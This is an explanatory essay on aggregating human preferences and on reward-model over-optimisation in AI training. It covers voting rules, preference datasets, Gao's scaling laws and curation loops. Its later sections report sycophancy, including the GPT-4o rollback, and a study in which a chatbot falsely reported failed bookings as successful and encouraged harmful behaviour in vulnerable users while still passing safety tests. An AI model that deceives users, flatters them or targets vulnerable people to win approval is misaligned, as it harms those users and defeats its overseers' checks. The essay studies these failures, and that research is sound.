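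A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select it. This isn't clearly a mistake. Since 40% of listeners rank melody A last and nobody ranks B last, a developer who wants something everyone can enjoy might well choose B.

The developer probably never made that choice. The result also depends on C, which nobody likes best. If people had compared only A and B, A would have the higher score. A also scores higher if the developer asks about B and C less than a third as often as about each of the other pairs. If the generator writes a near copy of C, B's average win rate rises to 0.8 and A's stays at 0.6. So the generator's output affects whose taste the score represents.

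Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant benefits each low-income student by 10 points and harms every other student by 1 point. If 20% of customers have low incomes, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons.

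More data wouldn't help, because the comparisons would be the same even if the low-income students cared only slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank items by average liking from comparisons alone. The pooled scores do rank them correctly if people's differences from the average behave like random noise with the same distribution for every item. Giving less weight to strong feelings is sometimes safer, since a minority may feel strongly about something dangerous.

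The Borda count also rewards some dishonest answers. If slightly more than a third of A's admirers claimed to like C better than B, B's average win rate would fall below A's. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but people who rate a product they use every day might.

### How much people differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. These participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They chose their own topics, but the instructions steered many of them towards values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

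Participants had already rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with averages between 86 and 89. Their ratings for value alignment averaged 54 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy.

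In the American sample, the most popular model came top 45% of the time when it appeared with three others chosen at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. Some of the other 55% may come from the same person favouring different models on different topics, rather than from differences between people.

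They also simulated what happens when a small group picks the model for everybody. Compared with a representative group of 100, a group of 100 white Americans tended to make a slightly better choice for the population as a whole but a worse one for non-white participants, which the overall average would not show.

PRISM rarely shows how different people judge the same answers, because participants wrote their own messages. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of 60 everyday requests. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests and picked one of four answers to each. One was a standard answer from a Llama model, and the researchers had chosen the other three to express different values, for instance one traditional,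 one secular and one balanced.

In every country, people's choices varied widely around a balanced average. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression over security. Only 41% of people had average scores within the models' range. Many of the rest may have wanted balanced answers rather than strongly traditional ones, since people's average was close to balanced.

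A reward model learns from people's reactions, and people can react only to the answers they see. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases on average. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers representing diverse values in a single request, the figure rose to 60%.

The researchers then tried to train models towards particular values. Models trained on the independent answers did little better than the originals. When trained on the deliberately varied answers, models with retrained parameters beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o, rather than people, picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from different sets of answers, but not how well they would learn from real annotators.

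Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between varied answers, made by 3,603 annotators. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single item.

### How reward models score disputed answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected even more reactions per item. For each of 50 open-ended requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, giving 18,750 ratings. For ten pairs of answers per request, 25 people also said which they preferred, giving another 12,500 judgements. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices split almost evenly across all the options.

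Jiang and colleagues compared people's average ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models and with grades from four language models acting as judges. Both the scores and the grades correlated substantially less with people's ratings when answers were similar in quality, and also when annotators disagreed about them. The researchers conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like about equally. A generator trained on those scores would learn to favour one good answer over others that people like just as much.

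Part of the fall may be statistical, because correlations usually shrink when the items vary less. Answers of similar quality vary little by definition, and answers that divide people tend to have middling averages. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.6 with people's ratings. On a subset whose ratings spread half as widely, the correlation would be about 0.35, even if the model's typical error stayed the same. The study shows that scores predict small differences in average liking poorly, but it's weaker evidence that disagreement itself causes reward models to fail.

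The study is named after a separate finding that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Of 750 metaphors from 15 other models, 80.5% mentioned a river and the rest used many different images. They also object to the similarity measure, because 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request still passed the original study's threshold of 0.8.

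Schaeffer and colleagues accept that one image dominates, and they don't re-examine the human ratings. Like Zhang and colleagues, they find that different prompts can produce more varied answers. If a developer shows people two river metaphors, the developer can't learn from their choice whether they would have preferred a metaphor about a candle.

### Alternatives to a single pooled score

One remedy is to give each item a distribution of scores. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model outputs an average, μ, and a spread, σ, and the chance that item a beats item b is

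P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve to a probability. This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions, except that the spread now covers differences between people too. A melody that divides listeners should get a large σ.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion the annotator had used. For 25.1% of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

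A second version, which assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, did worse when the researchers ranked answers by their average score, at 32.1%. Ranking each answer by the score it had only a 1% chance of falling below cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model.

That kind of caution works better for screening out harmful answers than for choosing melodies, because it discards anything a few people hate, even if everyone else loves it. The developer also can't see from the distribution which listeners like what, and careless answers can widen it just as real differences in taste do.

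A developer who can recognise each user could fit a separate reward model to each person or group, but getting enough data is difficult. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, whereas Pukdee and colleagues used 10,000 to fit just the last layer of each reward model. Developers can need less data from each person if they share most of the network between users and learn only a few numbers for each one, but a new user still starts with no reactions. Group models have more data but treat everyone in the group as having the same taste.

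*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models predict what suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's wishes, giving those that followed the list an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and those that avoided it about 1.5.

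The table gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, across three subject areas. Guessing gets 50%.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4–75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3–73.6 |
| GPO (personalised) | 58.8–67.6 |
| VPL (personalised) | 58.3–67.3 |
| SynthesizeMe (personalised) | 58.3–62.4 |
| PAL (personalised) | 48.8–51.5 |

The general models did best, although they received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what particular users want and what most people want. The two answers also differed somewhat in general quality, with average helpfulness scores of about 4.9 and 4.4, so a model could often pick the right one without knowing the user. Gemini-3-Flash may have had a further advantage because it wrote the answers.

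The personalised models' results are disappointing, but the test didn't suit them. The dataset has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt some methods that were designed to learn from several. They contrast their test with PersonalRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark that selects questions suited to personalisation but doesn't supply user profiles to the reward model. Neither test measures how well a system would do after months of real reactions from one person.

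Personal scores also don't help if the program has to release the same melody to everyone. The developer can then openly choose a voting rule. In the example with three melodies, majority voting picks A and the Borda count picks B. A rule that protects the least satisfied listeners also picks B, because nobody ranks B last.

Majority voting can fail to produce a winner. If a third of listeners rank melody A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B, every melody loses to another by two to one. Explicit rules also work best when many people judge the same items, which is rare outside datasets such as Community Alignment. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a generator also differs from an election because it can produce an enormous range of answers and changes while the data comes in. The developer would therefore need models to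 predict votes on new items, and those models need plenty of data from each group.

### Whether liking is the right target

The remedies so far all assume that a system should learn what people like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and argues against it.

Learning from listeners' reactions is easy to defend for a melody program, because the program exists to please listeners and they know best whether it does. A developer who used some other standard would have to justify it. If a reaction is a poor guide to liking, as viewing time can be, the developer can ask listeners a better question.

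Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single number can't represent everything people value. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale for comparing them. Suppose a listener can't choose between a requiem and a dance tune. If she liked them equally, a slightly better recording of the requiem should lead her to choose it, but she may still be unable to choose. A reward model has to give one piece a higher score or give both the same score, and neither option represents her preferences accurately.

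They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a comparison doesn't record. Two annotators may pick the same answer, one because it's honest and the other because it's flattering. Their data would be identical, even though they would disagree if they had to choose between an honest answer and a flattering one.

Annotators also usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows instructions. Their answers don't show what would be good for a user's life as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore accept reward models for limited tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as planning a trip, but reject these models as the basis for a general assistant that helps someone over many years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that training captures a snapshot of preferences that doesn't update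 by itself as the user changes.

They propose instead that a system follow the standards of its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good tutor, for example, won't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil would like that. The argument is strong for assistants and tutors but weaker for a melody program, which seems to fall under their exception for limited tasks.

Role standards don't remove the need for human feedback either, because somebody has to say what a good tutor does, and people will disagree about that too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to reach agreement instead of having a developer add up their preferences, but they offer this as a research agenda, not a tested method. In practice, much of the dispute is about whether to ask annotators which reply they like or which reply a good tutor would give.

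Some good work displeases its first audience, which is a problem even for a system that only makes art or theories. Part of the audience jeered at the premiere of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in 1913, and most geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912. A reward model fitted to those reactions would have steered a generator away from both the ballet and the theory.

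Someone who defends liking as the measure could reply that this developer asked too early or asked the wrong people. Listeners could rate a melody again a month later, and trained musicians might notice qualities that others miss on a first hearing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a similar idea, informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more or had thought longer. They consider it a partial solution.

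Delayed reactions take time to collect, and listeners who hated a melody may not come back to rate it again. Experts can all be wrong, as the geologists were, and their tastes may overlap only in part. Researchers have tried to measure this overlap among mathematicians. An expert panel may also like melodies that the program's actual audience never will.

It can also be unclear whether a later reaction is better informed than an earlier one. A listener who has studied jazz may hear structure that she used to miss. Another may have come to like the melody only because an app played it every day. Both would rate it higher the second time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people adapt their preferences to what is available, and that such changes don't make them better informed. To use delayed ratings well, the developer would need to know why each listener changed her mind, which the ratings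 alone don't show.

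## What happens when the system optimises the learned score

A reward model can predict people's choices fairly well on ordinary melodies and still be unreliable for finding the best ones. A melody can get a high score because people would like it or because the model overestimates how much they would. The harder a program searches for high scores, the more of these overrated melodies it finds.

### Picking the best of a hundred

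Suppose people's true liking for a program's melodies follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score equals true liking plus an independent error, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The score therefore has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top melody has an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5. Liking and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of this score. The top melody's expected liking is therefore about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the score had no error.

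Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When liking and error are independent bell curves with mean 0, an item with score s has an expected liking of

s × Var(liking) / (Var(liking) + Var(error)).

If the error variance fell to 0.25, the best of 100 melodies would have an expected liking of 2.2.

This kind of error is disappointing but never makes selection harmful. Under the formula, a higher score always means higher expected liking, so choosing from 1,000 melodies is still better than choosing from 100.

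The outcome is much worse when optimisation reaches items unlike any that people have judged. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer one was always better. The model learns to reward length, and a generator that optimises its score keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping.

Suppose one melody in 1,000 contains a screeching note that never appeared in the training data. The reward model happens to score these melodies at 10, but listeners' true liking for them is −3. The table compares the results with and without this glitch.

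| Melodies to choose from | Expected score, no glitch | Expected liking, no glitch | Expected liking, with glitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −3.0 |

With the glitch, liking rises at first because a small batch rarely contains a screeching melody. It falls as batches get larger, because a screech always gets the highest learned score when one is present, and a batch of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time. This rise and fall is called over-optimisation. A test on ordinary pairs of melodies would almost never reveal the problem, because so few pairs would include a screech.

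### Two ways to optimise

Choosing the highest-scoring of n items is called best-of-n selection. The KL divergence measures how much it changes the mix of items that people see. Take an item that scores higher than a share u of everything the generator produces. It wins if the other n − 1 items all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n items. Selection therefore makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. The average logarithm of this ratio over the winning items is

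KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original generator is 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000, whatever the reward model. Best-of-n therefore stays fairly close to the original generator, but it has to produce n items for each one it keeps.

For reinforcement learning, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the reward

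R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π₀ is the original generator's probability of writing that answer, and π is the trained generator's. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Besides keeping answers close to those the reward model knows, the penalty discourages the generator from writing the same kind of answer every time.

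If training reaches the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β), so the result depends heavily on β. In the screeching melodies example, training with β = 2 would raise their share of the output from 0.1% to about 10%, while β = 1 would raise it to 89%.

### Early measurements with people

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with real annotators. Their generator summarised Reddit posts, and they collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Optimisation worked well at first. People preferred the summaries of a generator with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%.

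They then trained several generators on an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different penalty strength, and asked people to compare the results with the original authors' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

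The reward model was also biased towards length. When annotators had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Still, the reward model was a much better target than ROUGE, a standard formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. With best-of-n selection, optimising ROUGE made summary quality peak sooner, and at a much lower level, than optimising the reward model did.

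### Gao's curves

Measuring the whole curve with people would have required a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the people with a model. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true measure of what people like. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised the smaller models' scores and used the gold model to score the results.

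They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. The gain in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Roughly, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β would double the maximum gain.

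Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning because it fitted better than the alternatives, but it can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so generators could optimise the learned score further before quality fell. More data helped too, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Four times as much data made the results substantially better, but going through the same data four times made no difference. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data.

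Making the generator larger had a surprisingly small effect. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A developer therefore can't apply a safe KL limit found for one method to the other. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

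The study's main limitation is that the gold model isn't a person. Its labels contained no random errors, and two reward models may make similar mistakes, which would hide some of the over-optimisation that people would notice.

### Later findings and remedies

Methods that train the generator directly on comparisons, like the one Oh and colleagues used, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It adds that reward models that reason better are not necessarily harder to exploit.

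Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. They treat the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and the developer learns nothing about any others. The gain from optimisation therefore can't exceed the expected quality of the best answer among those that people judged. If a share p of all answers would suit a new request and K is the allowed KL divergence, the average gain is at most

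σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Suppose σ = 1 and p = 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, the largest possible gain is about 3.3, and allowing a KL divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise it. With a million comparisons, the largest possible gain is about 4.5, and the KL divergence beyond which it stops rising is about 9.9. A hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. Collecting more comparisons lets a developer allow the generator to move further, but that distance grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

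Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A curve based on √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with labels that contained errors. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They used best-of-n and mathematically reweighted sampled answers instead of training a generator, and they left tests with human preferences for future work.

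Another remedy is to measure how uncertain the reward model is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), another survey, describes using ensembles for this. A developer could train five reward models and give each melody the lowest of their scores. If only one model overrates the screech, the other four will keep its score down. But if all five learned from data in which longer melodies always won, they will probably all overrate long melodies. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it.

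### Training on hearts

All these experiments used annotators or models that judged answers on request. Companies can also train on the reactions of people using their products, who react for their own reasons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to the Meta AI chatbot's responses.

Only about 0.1% of responses received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million examples they used to train a reward model. Before any generator had trained on this model, its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot correlated strongly (0.95) with the rates at which those versions received hearts.

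They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with the heart score weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version went to randomly chosen users and answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
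| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn, even though the user was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

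The reward model had learned a real correlation, but saying farewell in the middle of a conversation doesn't make the conversation pleasant. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score, which should allow goodbyes where they fit.

This differs from Gao's result because people's actual reactions kept improving. The version with the most weight on hearts got the most hearts. What fell was a separate helpfulness score from a reward model fitted to expert annotators' comparisons. Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on whether the company wanted hearts or useful answers. Han and colleagues treat hearts as a stand-in for satisfaction and prefer the version with a weight of 0.1.

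### Approval and sycophancy

A generator trained on approval may learn to agree with people and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to make answers seem better instead of improving them.

Sycophancy can arise even if the reward model makes no errors. Suppose users with a mistaken belief prefer an answer that agrees with them 60% of the time and one that corrects them 40% of the time. The agreeable answer's score should then be ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. If the original generator wrote both answers equally often and the developer trains it to the optimum with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer become 1.5^(1/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The generator now agrees with the user 98% of the time, although users prefer the correction 40% of the time. More data of the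 same kind would not fix this, because the 60% estimate is already correct.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' reactions sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

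OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked with Stiennon on the summaries, called using thumbs-up data risky in a comment that *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes.

The failure of the checks before release is better documented. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. Those reactions were unlikely to expose the problem, because the same kind of data had probably helped cause it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company has since said it will block a release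 over such behaviour even when its metrics are good.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A generator that can tell its users apart can behave differently with each of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this leads to. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations and trained the Llama model again.

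In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them.

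Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It gained the approval of the 2% without losing approval from the other 98%, who would have disapproved of such encouragement. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would find few bad ones.

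The simulation probably made the vulnerable users too easy to recognise, because the researchers had another model write signs of gullibility or dependence into those users' background descriptions. Real users don't have such descriptions, although long conversations and stored memories can contain similar clues. Williams and colleagues claim only that a small minority of real users might react as the simulated users did.

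Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

In the study's conversations about politics, the chatbot was sycophantic from the start and became more so with training, until it agreed with even the most extreme views. Yet on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often did no worse than before training, and sometimes did better. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence that training on approval has done no harm.

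### Music and watercolours

Over-optimisation is harder to measure in art because nobody has an expert benchmark for a melody. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the writer Gwern Branwen describes trying to improve computer-written folk tunes with OpenAI's published code. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the tunes in a text notation called ABC. Branwen collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training and sampling between November 2019 and January 2020.

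The training seemed to reduce repetition. But in blind comparisons, Branwen preferred the trained generator's tunes in 93 of 210 cases (44%). Chance could explain a result this far below half, but the result rules out a large improvement. The reward model predicted ratings poorly, and the generator easily found tunes that the model scored too highly. Branwen suspects there were too few ratings, since some of OpenAI's language tasks had needed up to 60,000.

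One failure came from a fixed rule in OpenAI's code, not from people's taste. The code automatically scored any text −1 if it had no full stop near the beginning, which was reasonable for English prose. Tunes in ABC notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got −1 and the generator couldn't learn anything until Branwen removed the rule.

A more successful project came in September 2026 from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Its *Training a coding model to paint watercolours* reproduces an idea by the designer Surya Narreddi. The generator, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, writes a short program that paints a hibiscus with simulated watercolours.

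Two models supplied nine tenths of the reward. HPSv3, a reward model fitted to many people's choices between images, represented average taste. The other, a general vision model, compared each new painting with four from a pool of 178. Other models had made the paintings in the pool and the article's author had rated each one by hand, so this comparison represented one person's taste. The last tenth of the reward went to programs that ran without cheating and to longer programs.

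| Run | Weight on the author's pool | Weight on HPSv3 | Training steps | Average reward, first third | Average reward, last third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv3 only | 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HPSv3-led | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Pool-led | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Each run used a different reward, so the final rewards don't show which run produced the best paintings overall. With HPSv3 alone, about three quarters of the improvement came from producing fewer bad paintings, such as nearly blank ones, and the best paintings hardly improved. In the other two runs the good paintings improved as well, if improvement means getting closer to paintings the author had liked.

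The paintings within each run came to look alike. The author blames a pool built around a single flower and a training method that favours whatever scores highest. The pool can't be the only cause, because the run that used only HPSv3 converged the most, with most of its paintings in the same colours. The author found the pool-led run the most varied and interesting, but that is one person's opinion, and the same person's taste had helped shape the reward. No audience compared early paintings with late ones, so nobody knows whether people had started to like the paintings less.

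The model also didn't follow the prompt's instruction to use 15 to 30 painted shapes. The average was between 7 and 9. The reward didn't depend on the number of shapes, so training didn't reinforce the instruction.

### What fresh reactions can repair

New reactions help most in correcting the reward model's errors on unfamiliar items. Once the model has learned from listeners' reactions to some screeching melodies, screeching no longer raises a melody's score. In a 2017 test by Christiano and colleagues, labels collected only at the start gave poor results, which is consistent with this.

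Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. Suppose the developer divides training into k equal rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and fits a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Fresh reactions therefore add βd ln k, so each additional gain of 0.69βd requires doubling the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Extra rounds also don't change the part of the error that α represents, which includes ordinary noise in the scores. Branwen's 23 rounds, with about 320 ratings in each, suggest that frequent retraining can't make up for too little data.

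Fresh reactions can't correct errors that people don't notice. Williams and colleagues collected new reactions in every round, but the chatbot's behaviour still got worse because users gave false booking confirmations a thumbs-up. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this source of over-optimisation, in which the labels differ from what people want.

A developer can sometimes help annotators notice more. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier OpenAI project, annotators gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. For the Reddit summaries, the researchers therefore gave annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work regularly. The annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This help only brings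 annotators up to the researchers' standard, so mistakes the researchers would also miss remain in the data.

The booking chatbot's developer could show users the tool's error message before asking for a reaction, or ask only after they had tried to travel. Either would turn many of the thumbs-ups for false confirmations into thumbs-downs. This is harder to do with advice about a career or a relationship, because the user may never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

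## What repeated rounds of choosing and retraining do to the system and to people

A developer can train a generator on people's choices without fitting a reward model. People pick their favourites among generated items, and the developer trains the next generator to imitate the picks. Researchers call this curation, and it can happen without anyone planning it. Midjourney's users ask for a larger version of the picture they like best out of four, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. Anyone who trains a generator on JourneyDB therefore trains it on those users' picks. The process resembles breeding pictures with Sims's program, except that retraining replaces random changes to formulas.

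### Two melodies

Suppose a generator can produce only two melodies, A and B, and A makes up a share p of its output. Each listener hears two melodies drawn at random and picks one. Both are A with probability p², in which case she has to pick A. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and she then picks A 60% of the time. If the developer trains the next generator only on the picks, A's new share is

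p′ = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2p².

The share rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 in the first three rounds. It reaches 0.89 after ten rounds and passes 0.99 after 22. The increase in each round is 0.2p(1 − p), so the share keeps growing until B has almost disappeared.

Listeners picked B over A 40% of the time throughout. If those picks came from a minority who always prefer B, the generator ends up making nothing they like. The result would be the same if listeners picked A only 51% of the time, but A would take about 150 rounds to reach a 95% share.

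Reference data changes this. If half of each round's training data comes from outside the loop and contains the two melodies equally, the update becomes

p′ = 0.25 + 0.6p − 0.1p²,

and A's share settles near 0.55. The table shows where it settles for other amounts of evenly split reference data.

| Reference data in each round | A's final share |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% |
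| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 51% |

The final share depends on both the reference data and listeners' preferences. If half of each round's data were reference data and 80% of that were B, A's share would settle at 24%, even though listeners prefer A.

### The general result

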